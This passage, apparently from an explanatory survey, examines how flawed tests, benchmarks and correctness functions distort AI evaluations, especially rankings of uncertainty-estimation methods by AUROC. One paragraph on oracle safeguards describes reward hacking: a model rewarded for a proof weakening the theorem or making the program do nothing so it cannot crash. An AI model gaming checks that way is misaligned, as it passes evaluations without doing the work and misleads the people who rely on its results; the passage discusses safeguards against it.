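Defenders of tests and proofs can reply that all these faults belong to particular tests and theorems. The pylint test could check the diagram instead of importing a function by name. The sympy task could include all three issues. A rewritten harness for the file library could read more than once. These faults are not a reason to give up on oracles, and faults in written tests, like those in written rubrics, are at least visible.

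This is a good reply, and repairs are getting easier. OpenAI's agents could examine hundreds of coding tasks in more depth than was once practical. Lim and colleagues used agents to write harnesses for 29 libraries that try every permitted sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover any program that follows the library's rules. The resulting theorems are harder to prove because the sequences can be any length, and the researchers released them as open challenges.

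Attempts to repair benchmarks have had discouraging results so far. Reviewers created SWE-bench Verified by screening SWE-bench for overly specific tests and incomplete descriptions, but an audit found the same two faults in many of the problems they had kept. SWE-Bench Pro, which was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified, added a list of requirements to each task to specify what the tests check. Many of its tests still enforce details that are not in the task. OpenAI now recommends having experienced programmers write benchmarks from scratch, which would at least avoid reusing tests written for another purpose.

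Fixing one problem with an oracle can also create another. Adding tests catches more incomplete fixes, but each new test may reject a good solution that the test's writer didn't think of. Listing every requirement makes the tests fair, but then the model no longer has to work out what the user needs, which is a large part of a programmer's job.

Some standards are also hard to write as tests. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but what makes a seat good depends on taste and on who sits in it. The maintainers' complaints about code quality seem closer to judgments about a seat, especially since they rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

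Oracles also need safeguards against models that pass them without doing the intended work. A model rewarded for completing a proof can earn the reward by weakening the theorem, or by changing the program so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. In the project on 123 libraries, Claude lost credit for each repair it made and gained some for proving which inputs the repair affected. People also audited the repairs.

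An evaluator can measure how far to trust a pass by having experts examine a random sample of the outputs that passed. If they find no faulty output among 100, the true rate of faulty outputs among those that pass is probably below 3%. OpenAI's two audits were not designed to measure this, since one started from problems that a model had failed and the other from tasks that a filter had flagged. The maintainers came closer because they reviewed changes that had passed, but they were deciding what to merge, which is a stricter standard than whether the code works.

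## How far the chosen definition of correctness changes the results

A faulty standard does not always change a study's conclusions. For example, models ranked in much the same order on the plain Japanese translation of HealthBench as on the version physicians had adapted. Rankings are less reliable when errors in the standard affect some of the models or methods being compared more than others. Research on uncertainty estimates is a good test case because it ranks methods by how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct, so every result depends on who or what labels the answers.

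### Confidence and AUROC

An uncertainty method gives each of a model's answers a confidence score, so that users can, for example, ignore the answers with low scores. Common methods include:

- Sequence probability, which multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer.
- Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.
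- Verbalized confidence, which is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- Probes, which are small classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal numbers.

Researchers usually compare these methods by AUROC (also called AUC), the same measure that Dubanowska and colleagues used for hallucination detectors. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers, so a method that is far too confident about everything can still score a perfect 1.

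Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and the answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are correct. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except the one at 0.5 and 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the correctness function wrongly rejects the answer at 0.8, there are still six pairs, but the answer marked correct has the higher confidence in only four of them. AUROC falls to 0.67, even though the model's answers and its confidence in them have not changed.

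### Random errors

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of a correctness function that mislabels each answer with probability p, regardless of the answer's content. They assumed equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The table shows the effect on a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 when p is 0.1. Each pair contains one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect.

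| Labels in the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled correct has higher confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| One wrong | 0.18 | 0.50, because both answers are really correct or both are really incorrect |
| Both wrong | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 0.78. The same steps for any p lead to a simple formula:

noisy AUROC = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

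A weaker method with a true AUROC of 0.65 drops to 0.62, while the better method drops from 0.85 to 0.78. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, but the better method still scores higher.

Noise does more damage when most answers are correct, as they often are with strong models. Santilli and colleagues derive a version that does not need equal numbers. It simplifies to:

noisy AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

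Here a is the share of answers labelled correct that are correct, and b is the share labelled incorrect that are incorrect. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the function mislabels 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones, it labels 180 answers incorrect, half of which are correct. The better method's score then drops from 0.85 to 0.67 and the weaker one's from 0.65 to 0.57. The better method still scores higher on average, but a gap of 0.10 is more likely to disappear by chance in a small sample than a gap of 0.20.

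### Errors that depend on length

The formulas fail if the correctness function's errors are related to the confidence scores. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length creates such a relation. Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has probability 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35.

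Word-overlap scores also tend to penalize length. If the reference is "Canberra" and a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", token F1 is only 0.29 when every word counts, so the common cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 would both reject the answer. A method that gives long answers low confidence will therefore seem to predict model errors when the answers are correct and the scoring function has marked them wrong.

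This can reverse a ranking. Take four equal groups of answers: short and correct, long and correct, short and incorrect, long and incorrect. Method X has a true AUROC of 0.85 and ignores length. Method Y has more confidence in short answers than in long ones and no other information, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Now suppose the correctness function rejects every long answer. Only the short correct answers count as correct, and AUROC compares them with the other three groups:

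| Short correct answers compared with | Method X orders the pair as labelled | Method Y orders the pair as labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long correct answers, wrongly rejected | 50% | 100% |
| Short incorrect answers | 85% | 50% |
| Long incorrect answers | 85% | 100% |
| Average | 73% | 83% |

The useless method now appears better than X. The function mislabelled a quarter of the answers, but if those errors had been random, X would have been ahead, at about 0.68 to 0.50.

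Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions on four question-answering datasets and four models. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the methods. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods when word-overlap and similarity scores determined correctness, but came last when models judged it. The three functions that agreed best with human labels also gave more stable rankings.

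They recommend model judges for this reason, but judges can share other biases with an uncertainty method. For instance, if the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence scores, it may mark its own wrong answers correct and also give them high confidence. Word-overlap scoring could have a similar problem with unusual words, which may both lower a model's confidence and make an answer less likely to match the reference.

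Answer length can still be a useful clue, since a model that doesn't know an answer may ramble. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures of length often match or beat more sophisticated detectors of false statements. When Ielanskyi and colleagues scored 14 methods by averaging several model judges, answer length was among the top three in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% for basic semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues had told their models to answer in one brief sentence, which may have made length less informative. An uncertainty method may therefore reasonably use length, but the errors in the labels should not depend on it.

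### Choosing a function that suits a method

If rankings depend on the correctness function, a researcher can promote a method by choosing a function that favors it. To measure how much this could raise a method's rank, Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the correctness function and settings that ranked each of their 14 methods highest, and compared that rank with the method's rank under the average of several model judges.

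A method that rates an answer by its least likely token gained the most. It ranked in the top three in 50% of cases, up from 12.5%. Perplexity, which is based on the average probability of the tokens, rose from 12.5% to 44%, and answer length rose from 31% to 56%. All but one of the 14 methods gained.

Some gain is inevitable, because trying many noisy rankings and keeping the best will make any method look better. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone has done this on purpose. But a researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports the one that gives the "clearest" results could get the same benefit without noticing.

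Some functions also have faults that few users would suspect. Widely used software for two word-overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE-2, gives an answer zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than four words for BLEU, or fewer than two for ROUGE-2. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so BLEU can give zero to an answer that is identical to the reference.

### How often researchers check, and what happens if they don't

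Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers from 2020 to March 2026 and found 67 that evaluated uncertainty methods on generated text. They classed 61 of these (91%) as labelling answers automatically, but this includes seven papers whose correctness function they could not identify, so only 54 of the 67 (81%) are known to do so. Only 14 of the 61 (23%) had checked those labels against human judgement.

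They then tested the effect of unchecked labels. Four models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. This gave 12 sets of 100 answers, one for each combination of model and question type. One researcher labelled every answer by comparing it with the reference answers. A second labelled two of the sets, and the agreement between the two researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on one set and 0.75 on the other.

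Seven uncertainty methods supplied confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), once with the human labels and again with each automated function. They also grouped the functions by how well they matched the human labels. The table averages their results over the 12 combinations, or 11 for the middle group.

| Automated function's F1 against human labels | Average rank of the truly best method | Average rank of the truly worst method |
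| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Below 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Under the poor functions, the best and worst methods were indistinguishable on average. In nine of the 12 combinations, the best method's average rank was between 4.4 and 6.4. For one model on TriviaQA, the ranking nearly reversed. The best method fell from first to an average rank of 6.3, while the worst rose from seventh to an average of 1.3 and its AUROC increased from 0.67 to about 0.96.

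The best method was sequence probability or a length-adjusted version of it in all three combinations where the best method stayed near the top. Poor functions also moved these methods up in five of the six combinations where their true rank was fourth. This suggests that the functions favored these methods regardless of how well they performed, which random errors would not do.

Functions with similar F1 scores, even around 0.8 to 0.9, could also produce quite different rankings, so a high F1 did not guarantee a reliable one. F1 depends on how many answers a function mislabels, but AUROC also depends on how confident the method was in those answers. Wrongly rejecting a correct answer lowers a method's AUROC most when the method was confident in it. Good methods are confident in most correct answers, so label errors tend to hurt the best methods most.

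The experiment used only questions with short answers and small models of at most 8 billion parameters, which may make different mistakes from current large models. With 100 answers, an AUROC is typically uncertain by about 0.05, which is more than the gap between the best method (0.68) and the fourth-best (0.65) in one combination. Some of the "truly best" methods may therefore have ranked first by luck. A method in first place can also only move down, so any labelling error would produce part of the pattern. But neither luck nor this effect explains why good functions mostly preserved the human ranking while poor ones did not.

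### Averaging, exact checks and validation

One remedy is to use several model judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate a method's AUROC separately for each judge and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, so a result could be off by 0.08, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little. The judging for all their experiments cost only about $40.

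Disagreement among judges also helps find faulty questions. One of the TriviaQA items that divided the judges most was a question about what kind of animals kodkods and margays are. Its reference answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat". Another was a question about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year".

Averaging can't remove errors that all the judges share. Ielanskyi and colleagues found such errors in tasks where a model has to write text that meets set requirements. Two texts can both meet the requirements and have nothing else in common, so judges did badly when asked whether an answer meant the same as the reference. Only the largest judges, with a more suitable prompt, ranked the uncertainty methods even roughly as an exact check did.

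Exact checks avoid this problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used a program to check the required text and unit tests to check code, though unit tests can also reject correct programs. The larger difficulty is that different methods did best on different kinds of task, so a method that predicts errors in code well may not do so for trivia. Exact checks exist for only some of the tasks people care about.

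Ilia and Aziz recommend validating an automated correctness function inside the experiment that uses it. A researcher would have people label a sample of the answers, rank the uncertainty methods once with the human labels and once with the function's labels, and compare the two rankings. Validation from an earlier paper is not enough, because the errors that matter depend on the questions, the model and the methods being compared. Ilia and Aziz found that a fairly small sample could separate good functions from bad ones. A sample of 100 can reveal a function that reverses the ranking, but it can't show which of two nearly equal methods is better.

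### Longer answers

All these problems get worse with longer answers. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated scores agreed with one of the researchers about which of two model outputs was more correct. They used 50 pairs from each of three datasets, leaving out pairs where the researcher had no preference. On two datasets of short answers, three scores (a word-overlap score, a model judge and AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency) matched the researcher's choice in 90% to 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. On news summaries, they matched it in only 66% to 76% of pairs, where guessing would match 50%. These figures are rough because they come from one person's judgments of 50 pairs per dataset, but the gap is large.

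The choice of correctness function can change whether a probe appears to work. Stacey and colleagues trained a probe to predict a model judge's verdicts on long answers to biomedical questions, then tested it on new questions from the same dataset. They scored how well it ranked the answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The same probe scored 0.69 with labels from the model judge, −0.08 (about random) with labels from AlignScore and −0.35 (worse than random) with labels from word overlap. On short answers, a probe trained in the same way scored between 0.57 and 0.86 under every function they tried.

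The probe may have learned patterns in the judge's scoring as well as the signs of a correct answer, in which case 0.69 overstates how well it detects correct answers. The low scores may understate this ability, because some of the model's answers to these questions were a bare "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gave them low marks. If such an answer was right, a probe that classed it as correct would be penalized.

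*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses generated tasks whose long answers are known in advance, so no judge is needed. In one task, a model multiplies two matrices, and a program checks every number. In tests of more than 50 models, confidence scores often failed to separate right entries from wrong ones, even when they separated better lines from worse ones. Step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence a poorer guide to which parts were wrong.

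Label errors can't explain these findings, because each task has exactly one correct output. Having only one correct output is also the main limitation. A summary or a piece of medical advice can be correct in many forms, so a method that finds wrong numbers in a matrix may still miss a false sentence in a summary.
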